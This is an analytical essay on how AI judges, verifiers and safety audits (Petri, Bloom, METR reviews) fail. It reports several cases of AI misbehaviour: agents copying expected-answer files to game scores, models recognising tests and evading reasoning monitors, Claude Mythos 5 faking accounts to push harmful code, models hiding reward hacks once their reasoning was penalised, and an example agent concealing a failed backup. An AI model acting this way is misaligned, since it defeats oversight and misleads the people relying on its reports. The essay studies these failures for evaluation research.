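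η(ρ‖g*‖² + g*·b),

where g*·b is negative if the bias works against real improvement. If it is −1 in the example, the expected change is −0.2η. Smaller steps, which dealt with the noise, now only slow the decline. Better averaging wouldn't help either.

Chojecki warns that a model verifying its own answers "inherits the generator's blind spots", which describes the danger better than the formula for this case does. In the formula, ρ is about 1, meaning that the verifier's scores track the truth almost perfectly, and the failure comes from noise.

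In this account, the expected update is zero if the verifier gives every answer the same score, so a model can learn only from a verifier that distinguishes between answers.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A popular way to train a model without an answer key is to have it answer each question many times and reward the answers that match the most common one. This reduces errors that vary between attempts but reinforces errors the model makes consistently.

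Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30% of questions, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Training makes the most common answer to each question more likely until the model always gives it.

| | First 70% of questions | Other 30% | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
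| Right before training | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| Right after training | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Average reward before training | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| Average reward after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model has improved from 51% to 70%, though its average reward makes it look perfect. But on the harder questions, ten attempts before training would include the right answer 97% of the time, and an outside check such as a calculator could have picked it out. Now no attempt is right. Every attempt also earns the same reward, so by Chojecki's result the model can learn nothing more from this training.

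The example treats each question separately. In real training, what a model learns on one question affects its answers to others, so it may end up above or below 70%. The reward would not show which, because a model that answered "7" to everything would agree with itself every time and get the maximum reward.

### Retraining on filtered answers

Developers can also train the next model only on the answers that a judge accepts. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 10% contain a mistake the judge shares and 20% contain other mistakes. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, all of those with shared mistakes and 10% of those with other mistakes. Assume each new model reproduces the mix of answers it was trained on.

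| Rounds of retraining | Right | Shared mistake | Other mistakes | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 13.3% | 2.7% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 29.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |

The first round clearly succeeds because the judge removes nearly all the mistakes it can detect. After the second round, accuracy falls while the judge accepts a growing share of answers. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in actual training when their weak judge had no critic.

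Accuracy declines because the judge rejects right answers slightly more often than it rejects the shared mistake. If it accepted every right answer, accuracy would level off at 87.5%, and the other 12.5% of answers would still contain the shared mistake. In both cases, a developer who checked a few hundred answers from each round against an outside source would see the problem long before the tenth round.

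### An optimiser that finds the judge's errors

An optimization loop can exploit a judge without retraining any model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and keeps the versions that score best. Most of these systems reviewed contracts and legal compliance.

In one case, the judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, so the optimiser added them to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding problems in contracts. In another, a software bug had marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it. Because of this one wrong label, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt,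 which removed a correct skill.

The optimiser was also supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the placeholder rubric scored best.

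Some agents cheated more directly. They found saved result files containing the expected answers and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%. The copying was discovered by accident, because one of the expected answers treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would have done. Wahi now plants impossible questions so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

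Wahi concludes that a model's verdict should be advice and that fixed rules should determine the outcome. One rule rejects any change that adds too many examples to a prompt, and another undoes a change if the pass rate falls. Over about 50 rounds, such rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. A model reviewer had already approved six of these, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

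These rules are useful, but only as reliable as the scores they use. A rule that protects the pass rate would have kept the deletion of the tax rules, because the wrong label made it look like an improvement. For the systems that write free-form text, a model judge also decides which cases pass, so a fixed rule can enforce the judge's mistakes as strictly as its correct verdicts.

Wahi's evidence is a set of single-author case reports that use one family of models and, for most tasks, fewer than 20 test cases. For the code ratings, a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. The cases show that such failures happen in real use, but not how often. More encouragingly, on the largest task the optimiser raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 cases it could learn from and by 10.5 points on 19 it never saw. The similar gain on the unseen cases is modest evidence, given how few there were,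 that the optimiser did more than memorise the first group.

### Why games are different

AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player at Go by playing against itself. Its generator and its opponent were the same system, so they shared every misconception. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) treats the game's win/loss rules as the verifier in self-play, and neither player can change those rules. If both copies overrate a position, one of them may still lose from it, and the loss corrects the belief.

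The same kind of loop can work wherever a program or proof checker evaluates the output. FunSearch, for example, has a model write programs for mathematical problems and keeps only those that score well when run.

A system that trains by playing against a copy of itself can use the rules to score every game correctly, but it gets evidence only from the games it plays. If neither copy ever tries a certain opening, an unfamiliar opponent may find a weakness there. Medical advice and research papers can't be scored by a fixed set of rules, so the evidence about them has to come from patients, laboratories or records that the models did not write.

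## Safety tests that developers run with their own models

No fixed set of rules can score whether a model deceives its users or resists shutdown. Developers therefore put the model in situations where it could do these things and see what it does. People take a long time to build such tests, and Anthropic points out that the tests soon become obsolete because they end up in new models' training data or the models become too capable for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, the company also considers the behaviour of modern systems too complex and varied for researchers to test by hand. Models now do much of this work, and they often come from the developer whose model is being tested.

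Anthropic has released two open tools of this kind, Petri and Bloom, and has used Petri in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### A simulated world

A researcher starts Petri with a *seed instruction*, a description of a situation to test. For example, it might describe an assistant that manages a company's email and finds signs of fraud. An auditor model writes the emails, plays the employees and makes up the result of each tool the assistant uses. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

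Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while Bloom measures how often a particular behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. An agent reads a researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what to look for. It then writes scenarios, acts them out with the system under test and passes the transcripts to a judge. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

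The researchers used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including carrying out sabotage when instructed to and encouraging a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. Designing, refining and generating the tests took only a few days.

Claude Opus 4.1 filled every evaluator role in those tests. In a further study of whether models favour themselves when they are supposed to be neutral, it was also one of the four Claude models tested, so it wrote, ran and judged a test of its own bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as the least biased of the four. This matched an earlier Anthropic test, which measured how much more often a model chose an option when the option was tied to its own identity. However, the researchers had modelled Bloom's examples on that earlier test, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement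 between two unrelated tests would be. The order of the other three models also changed considerably depending on how much reasoning the evaluator did.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) spread the roles more widely. The auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 scenarios on every model, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged all the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got the best results. Both came from companies that had supplied an auditor and a judge, and Opus 4.5 was one of its own judges. Since judges often prefer their own answers, a ranking based on Gemini's scores alone would be a useful check.

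### Judges against hand labels

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge against 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of 11 judges, and Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale, which matters most for a measure that counts high scores. The researchers found no systematic error in the few major disagreements.

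This is good evidence that the judge works in general, but 40 transcripts is a small sample. The true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only about three transcripts per behaviour, so the judge could be badly wrong about one behaviour and still score well overall. Gupta and colleagues add that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the judge's prompts by studying those models' mistakes.

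In a second check, the researchers instructed Claude models to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering users or becoming more and more cheerful, and hid these instructions from the model acting out the scenarios and from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

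The researchers knew which models they had altered, so this check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a transcript. But they gave Bloom the same description of each behaviour that they had given the altered model. So the result shows that Bloom can find a behaviour when it has been given a description of it and the model doesn't conceal it.

The Petri 2.0 release includes no comparison with human labels. People read the transcripts that the judges flag, so they can catch false alarms, but they won't find faults that the judges overlooked because they have no reason to open unflagged transcripts.

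### Faults that never reach the judge

A test can miss a behaviour because nothing in the conversation brings it out. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same scenarios. When GPT-5 acted them out, the model that was supposed to become more cheerful scored only about one point higher than the normal model. With the other three, the gap was about six points. A developer who had used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that there was nothing to find.

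The choice of model to write the scenarios also affects what a test can find. In Bloom's test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did. Both sets could fail to reveal a bias that a model shows only when answering hostile questions from the right.

A developer may release a model before the right safety test exists. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because researchers had not yet created the benchmark that measures it.

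Petri's scores don't show how often a model will misbehave when people use it. If a researcher doubled the number of scenarios that offer a chance to lie, the average score for lying would probably rise even if the model hadn't changed. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

### Faults that the judge accepts

The judge may also see a behaviour and not count it as a fault. Suppose a developer's training has taught all its models that an agent needn't mention a small failure if the rest of the task went well. An agent skips a broken backup and reports success. A judge from the same developer reads the whole transcript and gives it only 1 out of 10 for deception. A second judge from that developer would probably give a similar score, but a person who had lost files might give a much higher one.

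Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where the verdict depends on whether code works or whether an agent finished its task, because the judge may not be able to tell. This limits Bloom's usefulness for detecting sabotage. An agent that inserts a subtle bug and describes its work honestly in every other respect could look the same to the judge as one that did the job well. Running the code against independent tests would be a better check.

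### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model lies in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 70% of the test scenarios, the measured rate of lying is 3.7%. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls by about half, to 1.9%, although both versions lie equally often in real use.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But the new model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, described more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model may have become better behaved, better at recognizing simulated workplaces, or both.

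When a model recognises a test, the results don't always change much. In Bloom's tests of self-preference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself less in conversations where it showed signs of recognising a test. Removing conversations that had those signs or other flaws, such as an unrealistic setting, raised the measured bias only slightly. But this method can't remove conversations in which the model recognised the test without showing it.

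Developers can also make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios with more concrete details and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being in a test less often, by a median of 47.3%. Some models then took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the temptations had become so subtle that some models missed them. A more realistic test can therefore make a model look safer because the chances to misbehave are less obvious.

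The researchers had revised the scenarios until models mentioned tests less often. They expect unspoken recognition to have fallen as well but have no firm evidence of how much. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't require a model to mention its suspicions. A model sees a Petri transcript next to one from real use and is asked to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick Petri's half the time. It picked Petri's in only 4.6% of cases at first, and in 32.8% once the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

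The added realism didn't significantly change how often the models cheated on coding tasks. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that behaved well only in obvious tests should have cheated more as the tests became less obvious. But the test transcripts were still fairly easy to distinguish from real ones.

### Tests with real consequences

Petri and Bloom usually simulate the tools, so nothing the model does affects anyone. In AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, however, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious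 Code* (2026) reports that the model used accounts it had faked to pressure a real developer to accept harmful code.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated the behaviour and concluded that no other model they tested was as aggressive as Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If AISI had not investigated, the public might have heard only one of these explanations.

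A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A model that believed it was in a simulation could have regarded a real company's server as part of the exercise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the configuration error instead of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter.

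Anthropic's search for these cases also depended on models. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the missing transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, in August 2026 while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The new scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

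Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but limited check. A scan that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan would find a different kind of incident. Claude might also overlook behaviour in another Claude model's transcript if it would consider that behaviour acceptable. Having people read a random sample of transcripts would help find common faults, but would hardly help with ones this rare.

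### A penalty that taught silence

Many safety checks rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. A small training run at Google, not part of any production model, shows how that evidence can become less reliable. The system that penalised *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, accidentally had access to the model's written reasoning. A model that wrote "I'll just hard-code the expected answer" was therefore more likely to be penalised than one that hard-coded the answer without saying so.

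Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention went from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
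|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more and hiding four times as many hacks. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the concealment, although the evidence comes from only one small run and its comparison.

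*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Anthropic has this problem too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists a disclosure that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

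Training that discourages a model from writing certain thoughts also makes it harder to measure whether the model recognizes tests. If it writes "this looks like a test" less often, it may still recognize tests as often as before but no longer write that down.

### What METR could add

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines such tests with other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can be useful if it points to a gap in the argument that people can check. Claude's approval is much less useful, because a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve.

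In METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

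Arguing that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has the advantage of not depending on a judge's opinion of the model's character. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. It also assumes that the model didn't hide its abilities during testing, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

The outside reviewers had access to the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. But the internal report was their only source, so they could not have noticed an incident that the monitoring had missed altogether. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

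METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Extra access can therefore lead an outside reviewer to disagree with a developer's verdict on its own models.

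Readers can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the gaps. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from it.

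### Independent people and independent evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

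These are serious objections to relying on METR as a regulator, but weaker ones to using it as a source of evidence. A reviewer who had no ties to anyone at Anthropic but could read only the company's report would have to accept its account of what the models did. METR's involvement led Anthropic to transcripts that its own search had missed, and AISI discovered the behaviour of Mythos 5 by running the model itself. Both still needed Anthropic's cooperation, since METR couldn't search the company's records unaided and AISI needed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off to test it that way.
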